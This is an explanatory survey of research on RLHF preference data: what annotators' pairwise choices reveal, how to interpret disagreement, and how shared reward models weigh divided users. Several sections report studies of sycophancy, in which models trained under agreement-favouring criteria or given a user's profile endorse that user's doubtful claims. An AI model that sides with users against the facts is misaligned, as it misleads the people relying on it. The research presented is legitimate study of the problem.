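On the surveys, the judge was also confident less often when it knew less about the person. When the researchers cut the profile down to the person's religion, the number of confident answers fell from 480 to 10. On PRISM, the same cut reduced the number only from 120 to 92, and 88% of those answers were still correct. Dong and colleagues explain that one of the two chatbot answers was often so much better that the preferred choice was obvious regardless of who was asking. Many of the judge's confident, correct answers on PRISM came from pairs on which people hardly differ, and those pairs contain the least information about any one person.

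## What annotators' choices track

A pairwise comparison records that a person chose one answer over another on one occasion. A preference is a lasting disposition behind such choices. Someone who prefers short answers tends to pick them when other things are equal. Some preferences are tastes, such as a liking for bullet points, which people hold without expecting anyone else to share them. A value is a standard that a person would defend with reasons and apply to their own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy flattery and still think that an honest adviser shouldn't offer it.

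These are working definitions, and the field has no agreed set. In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) surveyed 95 papers and reviewed the frameworks researchers use to define values and preferences. They identified five unresolved challenges, some of them conceptual.

### One record, four reasons

Suppose the friend who wanted to borrow money now asks the user to co-sign a bank loan, and the user asks a chatbot whether to agree. Answer A, in three blunt sentences, warns that a co-signer may have to repay the whole debt and adds that friendship doesn't oblige anyone to take that risk. Answer B, in three warm paragraphs, wrongly claims that a co-signer owes only half and adds that friends should stand by each other even at some cost.

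Four annotators pick A, each for a different reason:

| Reason for picking A | Kind of reason | Change to B that would remove the reason |
|---|---|---|
| It is shorter | Taste | Cut B to three sentences |
| It is blunt | Taste | Take out the warm phrases |
| It gets the liability right | Belief about a fact | Correct the error |
| It denies a duty to take the risk | Value | Drop the appeal to duty |

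All four annotators add the same row to the training set, so each has the same effect on the reward model. A fifth annotator who clicked on A by accident would add that row too.

Two annotators can pick the same answer for different reasons, and only their choices on other pairs can reveal the difference. If one answer is short but contains an error and the other is long but correct, an annotator who cares most about brevity should pick the short one, while an annotator who cares most about accuracy should pick the long one. A researcher who could follow each annotator through enough pairs like this could work out what each one cared about. Most datasets don't arrange pairs this way, and many don't record which choices came from the same annotator, so researchers usually learn what the whole group's choices have in common.

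*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* compares how much 1,396 participants in PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations from many countries, said they cared about each of seven attributes with how they then rated 29,347 answers. These stated priorities tracked how participants perceived the answers but revealed little about which concrete features their ratings rewarded. Someone who puts accuracy first, for example, may sincerely reward whatever looks accurate. Specific requests were more informative. Length counted for less in the ratings of people who had requested shorter answers, even if they had done so in an earlier conversation, and for more in the ratings of people who had requested longer ones.

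### What the conversations are about

Much of the research on recorded choices uses two public datasets. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, where HH stands for "helpful and harmless", holds about 170,000 comparisons by crowdworkers. For the helpfulness part, the workers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. The other dataset comes from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a public website where visitors type their own prompts, read two answers, usually from different models, and vote for one.

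In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) drew up seven categories of human values from journals of philosophy and of science and technology studies, to find out which values RLHF datasets contain. Five researchers sorted 6,501 conversations from HH-RLHF into the categories, after a trial on 200 shared items in which they agreed closely (0.85, where 1 is perfect). Information seeking was the most common category, with 37% of the conversations, followed by wisdom and knowledge with 31%. Justice and the rights of humans and animals was the least common, with 3%. The team then trained a classifier on these labels that was right about 80% of the time. When they ran it over all of HH-RLHF and two other datasets, information and knowledge dominated in all three.

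The labels barely differ between the texts annotators chose and the ones they rejected. The classifier put 33.84% of the chosen HH-RLHF texts under wisdom and knowledge and 33.71% of the rejected ones. For justice and rights, both figures were 1.76%. Both texts in a pair contain the same user request, which largely determined the category. For example, the classifier put a question about losing ten pounds under well-being, and would have done so whichever diet advice annotators preferred. The classifier also processed at most 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words) of each text, so in long conversations it may have missed the reply that differed.

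*Value Imprint* therefore measures what the conversations are about. This still affects training, since a reward model can't learn much about justice from a dataset that rarely discusses it. A manual review of the conversations also found replies that annotators had preferred but few developers would want a model to copy. In one case, a user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, and the assistant suggested changing the definition of "woman".

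### Rules that reproduce the choices

Another approach looks for a short list of rules that would lead to the same choices. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed the procedure of Constitutional AI. They started from recorded choices and searched for principles that an AI judge could use to reproduce them:

$$\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(\text{recorded choices},\ \text{judge's choices under } c\big)\quad\text{with } |c|\le n$$

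Here c is a list of at most n principles, and agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge, following c, picks the recorded answer. The search has five steps:

1. A language model reads each pair with its recorded choice and proposes principles that would explain it, such as picking the more polite answer.
2. A program groups principles with similar wording.
3. It keeps one principle from each group at random.
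4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, marking which answer it favours or that it isn't relevant.
5. The program discards principles that don't help or that rarely apply, and keeps those with the largest surplus of correct over incorrect predictions.

Findeis and colleagues reversed every choice in a set of human comparisons to test whether their method of drawing principles from comparisons was only recovering GPT-4o's own preferences. Without principles, GPT-4o matched only 27% of the reversed choices. With principles drawn from 65 reversed pairs, it matched 66% of the choices in 65 new reversed pairs, so the principles did carry information from the data.

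Some rules that matched annotators' choices are ones nobody would write into a constitution. Picking the answer that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57% of choices in Chatbot Arena and 58% in PRISM, on the 97% of pairs where the rule applied. Picking the answer that stressed neutrality over information matched 58% of the relevant choices in PRISM but only 41% in Chatbot Arena. Annotators may not have followed either rule. Longer answers often contain more information, so a person who wants more detail will appear to prefer length. Findeis and colleagues stress that their principles are correlations, and that several different lists of principles may fit the same data equally well.

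They also wrote lists of three principles for two individual Chatbot Arena users, who had made 9 and 12 choices. Each list helped the judge reproduce its own user's choices and worked poorly on the other's. But they tested each list on the same choices they had used to write it. With nine choices, a rule unrelated to the user has about a 2% chance of matching at least eight, so if fifty such rules were tried, about one would match that many by luck. The result shows that a readable personal constitution is possible, but more choices are needed to tell whether it describes the person.

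### Features that predict the choices

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) separates what a dataset could reveal about people from what the people in it chose, which the other methods do not distinguish. The paper calls the ways in which paired answers differ "measurable preferences". If both answers in every pair recommend budget hotels, for example, annotators' choices can't show whether they like luxury. The paper calls the differences that predict which answer annotators chose "expressed preferences".

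Their method begins by turning each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its content, and subtracting one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each input with a few features from a larger stock, then reduces the difference to about 4 active features out of 32. A language model looks at pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in a phrase, such as "uses emojis". The researchers keep the description only if it also works on pairs the model hasn't seen. The annotators' choices come in at the last step, through a regression:

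$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma(a + w\,z + g\,\ell)$$

where z is how much more strongly A shows the feature than B, ℓ is the difference in word count, σ is the curve from the Bradley–Terry model, and a, w and g are fitted numbers. A positive w means that the feature goes with winning between answers of the same length.

On average across seven datasets, these few features recovered about two-thirds of the predictive power of a full reward model. They also matched what people wrote about their own choices better than chance would. In 60% of 5,000 written explanations from the dataset Community Alignment, the annotator's reason matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive ones. Some of the larger effects differ sharply between datasets:

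| Dataset | Feature of an answer | Change in win rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
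| Community Alignment | Stresses environmental sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Annotators in Community Alignment tended to reject responses that mentioned sustainability, probably because they disliked digressions rather than because they opposed sustainability. Three-quarters of them placed themselves at the political centre or on the left, and when Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the request. A reward model could still learn to penalise the subject itself, even where it is relevant, such as when a user asks how to insulate a house.

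Chatbot Arena voters' dislike of refusals is easier to accept as real. In the strongest examples, one model had correctly refused a toxic request, the other had often written something unsafe, and voters overwhelmingly chose the model that hadn't refused. Reversing the choice in 1,000 such pairs raised a reward model's accuracy on safety questions from 9% to 46% (guessing would give 25%) without harming its other scores. A feature of the responses can therefore affect a trained model whether or not it was the reason for the annotators' choices.

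The method is poorly suited to detecting when annotators choose a response for its accuracy. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers because the embeddings are unlikely to show whether a statement is true. In the co-signing example, their features might pick up length, tone and the appeal to duty, but probably not the mistake about liability, so an annotator who chose A because B got the law wrong would look like someone who likes blunt answers.

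Each effect is also an average over people. In Community Alignment, the preference for lists over paragraphs was one of the strongest, but an estimated 18% of annotators leaned the other way. Using up to 16 conversations from each frequent annotator to fit a personal weight for this one feature improved predictions of their other choices by about one percentage point. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) reports that a fairly small set of preferences covers much of the variation between people. If that holds generally, a developer could use the same features for everyone and would need to learn only a few weights for each person.

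### Whether annotators reward agreement

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user, is the best-studied flaw that might come from human choices. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, using a language model to label features of the answers and a statistical model to predict annotators' choices from those features. With other features held equal, matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of an answer being chosen. Truthfulness also raised an answer's predicted chance of being chosen.

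Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta revisited this explanation in 2026. They argued that agreeing with a user is often right, so a preference for agreement is a problem only when the claim deserves a challenge. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and kept the 41,783 in which the user made at least one claim. An AI grader labeled how well supported each claim was, using labels such as valid, contested and invalid. It then rated each answer's agreeability on a seven-point scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6).

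Annotators in Community Alignment chose from four answers at a time, and the researchers split each set into pairs. The net gap below is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | Pairs | Net gap, in points | Chosen answer more agreeable | Chosen answer less agreeable | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 18,060 | +10.6 | 35.5% | 24.9% | 39.6% |
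| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | +8.6 | 28.4% | 19.8% | 51.8% |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | +1.5 | 15.8% | 14.3% | 69.8% |

Pairs that tie on agreeability reduce these gaps. When the two answers differed in agreeability, annotators chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Some of this modest preference comes from annotators rejecting answers that challenged the user without good cause. In all three datasets, chosen answers were less likely than rejected ones to contain such challenges.

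The gaps vary with the kind of claim:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that annotators' preference for agreement is weak and often concentrated where agreement is appropriate, which weakens the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter. That conclusion is fair for HH-RLHF and Community Alignment but too generous for Chatbot Arena, where the gap was larger on invalid moral claims than on valid factual ones. The study reports results for any group with more than 100 pairs and gives no margin of error in this breakdown. In a group near that minimum, chance could move the gap by about 15 points either way, so the +23.4 gap needs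 checking before anyone relies on it.

The 2023 and 2026 results are compatible. The earlier researchers asked how agreement affects annotators' choices when truthfulness and other features stay the same, while the Meta team counted how often annotators chose the more agreeable answer, without adjusting for anything else. Training can amplify a small bias in the recorded choices, but the Meta team didn't train a model on them, so they can't say how much sycophancy would result.

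All of these figures depend on an AI grader. When judging whether an answer agreed inappropriately, it matched the majority of three of the study's authors on 275 of 299 test answers. In all 24 errors, the grader found fault where the people didn't. On a further 99 expert-labelled cases, it was right 92 times. Most of its errors there confused neighbouring steps of the agreeability scale, such as implicit and explicit validation, and the gaps above are calculated from those steps. Two other AI graders found gaps in the same direction. But a moral claim counts as "invalid" here because a language model judged it so, and other language models may judge such claims similarly.

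### Agreement from criteria and profiles

The rest of the Meta study is about two sources of sycophancy that don't involve annotators. In one experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 appealing values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour agreement. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one set of grading criteria that emphasised it and one that favoured its opposite. The prompt didn't mention sycophancy, but the criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

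The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, against each set. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on emphasised values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for their counterparts and 37.89% for a model trained under a neutral judge. The 2.95-point difference between the first two groups is small, but it was in the same direction for all 20 values and grew throughout training. The researchers had selected values likely to produce this difference, so the experiment demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't measure how common the problem is. For 20 values drawn at random, the difference was positive for some and negative for others.

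The other experiment tested 14 finished models on 3,298 messages. A language model wrote each message in the voice of one of 953 invented people, to tempt the tested model into endorsing a doubtful claim. Putting a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. When a long conversation separated the profile from the message, the increase over no personalisation shrank to between 2.4 and 3.5 points.

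The invented people express themselves more uniformly and clearly than real users, so the effect is probably smaller in practice. It still matters for attempts to represent individuals, because a profile meant to help a model serve one person's preferences also led these models to accept that person's mistakes.

### The annotator's role

Datasets also differ in whose claim an answer endorses. Chatbot Arena voters write their own prompts, so a visitor who describes a quarrel and asks who was right is choosing between an answer that takes their side and one that doesn't. An HH-RLHF worker faces the same choice but is paid to play the part of a user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people in Community Alignment, a project designed to study diverse values, may have been thinking more explicitly about values when they judged answers. The same person could therefore pick an answer as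 a visitor and reject it as an annotator, even if their values hadn't changed.

The study did not test this interpretation of the differences between the datasets, which varied in their prompts, models and people as well as in the role. Chatbot Arena had more users who had signalled that they didn't want to be contradicted, and the preference for agreement was generally stronger among such users. When its users had invited criticism and their claim was invalid, the gap was slightly negative, at −3.5 points.

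Instructions affect the choice more directly. If a company tells its annotators that good answers are brief, an annotator who would want the warm letter for herself may pick the blunt one because it follows the rule. Her choices are then better evidence of the company's guidelines than of her taste. Anthropic's change of instructions before the final tests of Constitutional AI had this kind of effect.

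What annotators' choices track depends on the answers they compare as well as the wording of the task. PRISM and Community Alignment both told annotators to start conversations guided by their values, but Movva and colleagues found different measurable preferences in the two datasets. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the topic. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values, and these differed more in content. A PRISM annotator with firm views on abortion might have had to choose between an answer with some information and a refusal to discuss it. Picking the informative answer would show that she wanted an answer, but not which side she was on.

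Researchers would need to show the same people the same pairs under different instructions to separate annotators' own preferences from the role they were asked to take. Neither Movva and colleagues nor the Meta team did this. The 2025 textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists as an open question whether labelling many pairs gradually shifts an annotator's own preferences. It also notes that outsiders can't check whether a finished model behaves the way its annotators were told to prefer, because companies keep their training data and guidelines private.

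## What disagreement between annotators means

Suppose a hundred annotators compare the two letters that refuse a loan to a friend. Fifty pick A, which refuses in the first sentence, and fifty pick B, which begins with the friendship. Every annotator may waver, picking A on one day and B on the next. Half of them may always pick A and the other half always B. Or none of them may have a preference, and they chose only because the form required an answer. A real vote can mix all three.

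An agreement rate doesn't separate the sources of disagreement. InstructGPT's annotators disagreed with one another about 27% of the time, and many different mixtures of sources could produce that figure. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows which sources a developer can tell apart, given what the annotators have a chance to report. Its results don't depend on the Bradley–Terry model or any other formula for turning choices into scores.

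### Direction, persistence and indecision

Saravanan and colleagues assume that each person has stable tendencies towards a given pair of answers. On any one occasion the person prefers A (counted as +1), prefers B (−1) or does neither (0), where "neither" covers ties, refusals and indecision alike. For each person, m is the probability of preferring A minus the probability of preferring B, and a is the probability of neither. Three numbers then describe the whole population's response to the pair:

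$$\mu = \text{average of } m, \qquad \tau = \text{variance of } m \text{ between people}, \qquad \alpha = \text{average of } a$$

The average direction, μ, ranges from −1 (everyone always prefers B) to +1 (everyone always prefers A). Persistent disagreement, τ, is zero if everyone has the same tendency, even if their individual choices are inconsistent. The undecided share, α, is the proportion of occasions on which people have no preference.

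Someone who prefers A 69% of the time and B the rest has an m of 0.69 − 0.31, or 0.38. If everyone in a population is like this, μ is 0.38 and τ is 0. If instead 69% of people always prefer A and 31% always prefer B, μ is still 0.38, but τ is 1 − 0.38², or about 0.86. Both populations produce 69 votes for A in every hundred.

A forced choice also turns every "neither" into a click. Saravanan and colleagues assume that undecided people are equally likely to click on either answer. The expected share of votes for A is then (1 + μ)/2, a formula that contains neither τ nor α. With enough anonymous forced choices, a developer can estimate μ as precisely as they like, but the votes only set limits on the other two:

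$$\alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

When a large majority votes the same way, there can't be much indecision, and undecided people can't be firmly opposed to each other. If 95% of votes go to A, μ is 0.9, so α is at most 0.1 and τ at most 0.19. The limits are much looser when the vote is close. Any combination of α and τ within the limits would produce exactly the same votes, so collecting more votes of the same kind can't narrow the limits.

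Even μ describes only how people choose, not how much they care, so sixty people who mildly prefer A outvote forty who would find A hurtful. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues more generally that anonymous comparisons can't reveal a population's average reward when its members differ. It also finds that even minimal information about annotators can help substantially.

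### Three explanations of an even vote

In an even vote μ is 0, and the limits reduce to the condition that τ and α add up to at most 1. The extreme cases are the three explanations of the vote on the loan letters:

| Population | τ | α | Two people disagree | One person changes their choice when asked again | Would decline to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
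| Firm and opposed halves | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Each case calls for a different response. If everyone wavers, the developer can average out the disagreement as noise. Here the average shows that the letters are equally popular, so either will do. If half the annotators firmly prefer one letter and half firmly prefer the other, averaging hides that either choice disappoints half the users every time, and the developer should try to serve each person separately. If nobody has a preference, the developer should ask for more information or leave the pair undecided.

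Mistaking people who waver for people with stable but differing preferences does harm, and so does the reverse. A developer who personalises for people who waver will record each person's latest arbitrary choice as a lasting preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that no analysis of anonymous forced choices can avoid such mistakes. When two populations produce the same votes but call for different responses, any rule based on the votes alone will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

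### Asking the same person twice

The table suggests a way to find the firm and opposed halves, which is to show some annotators the same pair again. Take a person who picks A with probability p. If they choose twice, their choices differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is one half for someone who tosses a coin and zero for someone who always picks the same letter. A second person picks A with probability q, and the two of them disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average rate at which each disagrees with themselves leaves

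$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)-\big[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\big]=(p-q)^2$$

Chance variation contributes to both kinds of disagreement, so it cancels, and what remains depends only on how far apart the two people's tendencies are. Averaged over random pairs of people, (p − q)² is twice the variance of p. Since m = 2p − 1, the variance of m is four times the variance of p, and so

$$\text{disagreement between people} - \text{disagreement with oneself} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

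Suppose two randomly chosen annotators disagree about the loan letters with probability 0.5, while an annotator who sees the letters again switches with probability 0.1. The gap is 0.4, so τ is 0.8. These rates would fit a population in which half the people pick A about 95% of the time and the other half pick B about as often. In an even vote, τ and α can't add up to more than 1, so the undecided share, α, is at most 0.2.

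A low τ is harder to interpret. If both probabilities were 0.5, τ would be 0, and the developer still wouldn't know whether people wavered or had no preference. A low τ can also hide real but weakly expressed differences. If half the people pick A 60% of the time and the other half pick B 60% of the time, τ is only 0.04. Like reward model scores, τ depends on both differences in utility and choice steepness, so opposed groups who choose erratically have almost the same τ as a single group.

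### Letting people decline

If annotators can abstain, α is the share who do, and the average direction, μ, is the share who pick A minus the share who pick B. If 40% pick A, 20% pick B and 40% abstain, μ is 0.2 and α is 0.4. But τ could be anything from 0 to 0.56, because one answer per person doesn't show whether those who chose would choose the same way again. Determining all three numbers requires both an abstain option and asking each person the same question more than once.

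The abstain option also keeps undecided people from biasing the estimate of μ. The assumption that they toss a fair coin when they have to choose is the most favourable case for forced choice, and it may not hold. Suppose nobody prefers either loan letter, but 70% of people click on B because it is longer and looks like more work went into it. The vote is then 70 to 30 for B, although μ is 0. Saravanan and colleagues show that forced choices don't reliably identify even the average direction when we don't know how undecided people click.

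A single abstain button still doesn't distinguish annotators who find the two letters equally good from those torn between kindness and candour. The first group will be happy with either letter, while the second may be unhappy with both and perhaps want a third. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare" would distinguish them, and Christiano and colleagues gave their annotators both options. Developers can also use ties in training. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) changes DPO so that a tie is a third possible outcome with its own probability.

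An α of 0.3 could mean that 30% of people never have a preference about the pair, or that everyone lacks one 30% of the time. Offering the same people the abstain option twice shows which is closer to the truth, and whether people who often decline tend to favour a particular answer when they do choose.

### How far to trust the repeats

The τ/2 formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their stable tendencies, which is doubtful because people remember their earlier answers. Suppose every annotator is equally likely to choose either loan letter, but on the second showing 80% recall their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent. The other 20% choose afresh and half of them switch, so 10% of annotators change their answer. Two different annotators still disagree half the time. These are the same figures that gave a τ of 0.8 above, but here the annotators have no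 lasting differences.

Interface habits can have the same effect. An annotator with no preference who always clicks on the left-hand answer will look perfectly firm if the positions never change. Shuffling the positions independently each time fixes this. Memory is harder to deal with. It helps to put many other pairs in between or wait a few weeks, but people may change their minds during a long wait, which raises their disagreement with themselves and makes τ look too small. A sensible study would try several delays and check whether the estimate stays the same.

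Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data. They simulated pairs from three kinds of population, with (τ, α) set to (0.02, 0.02), (0.35, 0.02) or (0.02, 0.35), and used the same values of μ for all three. A simple rule then chose whether to ask for more information (if the estimated α was above 0.15), personalise (if only the estimated τ was above 0.15) or treat the disagreement as noise (if neither was). With 512 anonymous choices per pair and nothing else, the rule did little better than guessing. Adding repeats made it possible to identify the pairs that called for personalisation, and adding an abstain option did the same for those that called for more information, but both were needed to recover all three responses reliably.

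Since the simulated people followed the assumptions of the proofs, these tests check the algebra and the estimators, but they can't show whether real annotators behave this way. They also make the method seem to need few answers, because they used at most 64 repeats and 64 answers with an abstain option per pair. For one pair at the same distance from the thresholds, the paper's guarantee of being right with 95% probability requires about 36,000 anonymous choices, 9,100 repeats and 570 answers with an abstain option. That bound is very cautious, but InstructGPT had a single annotator for most pairs, so in practice a developer would have to combine many similar pairs and assume that people's tendencies carry over from one to the next.

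### Choosing among three answers

A large τ shows that people differ over one pair of answers. To serve them, a developer also needs to know what kinds of people there are and what each kind would prefer in other comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) studies whether comparisons can reveal these hidden types. It describes each answer by known features, such as brevity and warmth, and gives each person a weight for each feature. A person's score for an answer is the weighted sum of its features, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The aim is to recover the distribution of these weights across the population.

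The negative result has a short proof. If half the people have some set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, their preferences cancel out and the vote is even on any two answers. A population split between people who love short letters and people who love long ones therefore produces the same even votes as a population split between people who love warmth and people who love bluntness. If each person makes only one choice between two answers, the developer can't tell which population they are dealing with, even with infinitely many people.

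Asking each person to choose the best of three answers can distinguish a population that is divided over length from one that doesn't care about it. Suppose a short, a medium and a long letter are otherwise alike and have brevity scores of 1, 0 and −1. If half the people have a weight of 2 on brevity and the other half −2, the short and long letters each get about 44% of the votes, and the medium one gets only 12% because it is hardly anyone's favourite. If nobody cared about length, each letter would get a third. In both populations, a vote between any two of these letters would be even.

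The general result, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from econometrics, says that choices among three or more options identify the whole distribution of weights, even with one choice per person. It needs several assumptions besides the known features and the weighted sum:

- Extreme weights must be rare enough, which holds for most common distributions, including the normal.
- The answers must vary enough along every feature, including by very small amounts.
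- A person's weights must be unrelated to the prompts and answers they see.

The last of these assumptions may hold when a company assigns prompts to annotators at random. It's much less plausible when people write their own prompts, as Chatbot Arena's visitors do, since someone who likes long, careful explanations probably asks different questions from other people. Treating the features as known is also a large assumption, because a real reward model learns its own.

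The case against comparisons of two answers is also narrower than the paper's abstract suggests, because the proof covers only one choice per person rather than any finite amount of data. If a developer can link two choices to the same person, the counterexample no longer works, because someone who prefers short letters will tend to pick the short one both times. Chidambaram and colleagues themselves show that many varied comparisons can identify one person's weights. This requires at least as many independent comparisons as there are features, as well as the probability of each choice, which a single click doesn't reveal. A realistic reward model has thousands of features, so each person would have to make thousands of comparisons.

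They tested the idea on simulated users with one of three invented personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made a single choice between phrases such as "act wild and crazy", from either two or three options. An algorithm called EM-DPO then estimated how likely each user was to belong to each hidden group, trained a separate model for each group with users weighted by those probabilities, and repeated both steps. The table gives the accuracy of the best resulting model for each personality:

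| Training data | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, groups hidden | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Three options, groups hidden | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Large dataset, groups known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Adding a third option to the comparisons helped on the two opposed groups, as the theory predicts, but most of the gap to the models trained with known groups remained. Part of the gain may be simply because choosing the best of three options gives more information than choosing the better of two.

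### Why annotators split in practice

Real disagreements often have an understandable cause. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. The paper counted a pair as diverging if its annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless everyone reported only ties or slight preferences. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were diverging, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

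Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the diverging pairs and labelled the likely causes. A pair could have more than one:

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| The request has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
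| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Whether the model can do the task | 4% | 4% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. When asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and the annotators disagreed about which answer was better. The percentages are rough, because the researchers developed the categories on 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and checked their labels on 50 more. Three of the researchers labelled those 50 pairs independently and agreed moderately (just under 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

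Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes and that treating them as noise is a mistake. The warning to developers not to treat disagreement as noise seems right to me, but the data can't establish that most of it comes from individual tastes.

This reading of the pairs suggests a high τ but doesn't measure it, which would require each annotator's answers to the same pair on separate occasions. A large difference in length between two answers can make people with lasting tastes disagree, but it can also make people without such tastes answer the same pair inconsistently.

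Even when a difference lasts, personalisation isn't always the right response. One HelpSteer2 user asked a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described such a server, and the other imitated its command prompt. Annotators who read the request differently might stick to their choices every time, producing a high τ, but the best response is to find out what the user meant. An annotator who spots an error will also keep rejecting the faulty answer while a colleague who misses it keeps choosing it, and in that case the developer should correct the answer. Saravanan and colleagues similarly warn that τ may reflect different grading standards or readings of the task as well as different values. Some disagreement also disappears once people talk, as it did when OpenAI's researchers discussed pairs of summaries.

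Ordinary reward models learn little about disagreement between annotators. Developers commonly reduce several annotators' judgements to a majority vote before training. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on combined labels from HelpSteer2 to predict scores from 1 to 5. It separated the two answers by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed on a winner, and by 1.34 points when they were substantially divided. Even when most annotators had called a tie, the gap was 0.86. Training on every annotator's judgement separately did not solve the problem. A model that predicts a spread of scores for each answer, instead of a single number, was better at telling divided pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such a model needs divided pairs in its training data, but the original public release of HelpSteer2 had filtered out those with high disagreement.

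## What a shared score does to people who disagree

Some disagreement lasts however often a developer asks again. A shared reward model, fitted to everybody's comparisons together, must still give each answer a single score, so the fit determines how much each person's preference counts. Suppose a chatbot's users are divided over the two letters that refuse a loan to a friend, with utilities from 0 (useless) to 1 (ideal):

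| Users | Letter A, which refuses at once | Letter B, which opens with the friendship |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 40% | 0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.88 |

The majority finds both letters good and slightly prefers A, the blunt one, which the minority could never send. B has a much higher average utility. But if everyone always picks the letter they prefer, A wins 60% of comparisons and the reward model scores it higher. Averaging assumes that a utility of 0.8 means as much for one person as for another, and we can't confirm that from comparisons.

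### Noise and strength of preference

B can win the count if people choose less reliably. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a majority user picks A with probability σ(0.2β) and a minority user with probability σ(−β), where β is choice steepness:

| Steepness (β) | Majority user picks A | Minority user picks A | A's share of all choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 27% | 44% |
| 5 | 73% | 0.7% | 44% |
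| 10 | 88% | 0.005% | 53% |
| No noise | 100% | 0% | 60% |

At a steepness of 1, the majority's mild preference moves its choices only 5 percentage points from an even split, while the minority's strong preference moves its choices 23 points. The σ curve is nearly straight around zero, so each person's lean is roughly proportional to how much they care, and adding up choices comes close to adding up utilities. At a steepness of 10, minority users reject A almost every time, so disliking it twice as much would barely change their choices. The majority's lean, however, has grown from 5 points to 38. A overtakes B at a steepness of about 8, and when choices are nearly certain, the count reflects only how many people are on each side.

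Noise also means a developer needs more comparisons to find the answer. At a steepness of 0.1, A's share is 49.3%, and a developer would need about 20,000 comparisons to distinguish that from an even split with reasonable confidence. At a steepness of 1, about 250 comparisons would be enough.

The count reflects strength of preference only if everyone is about equally noisy, because comparisons can't separate steepness from utility. With the same utilities, but a steepness of 5 for majority users and 1 for minority users, A would win 55% of comparisons.

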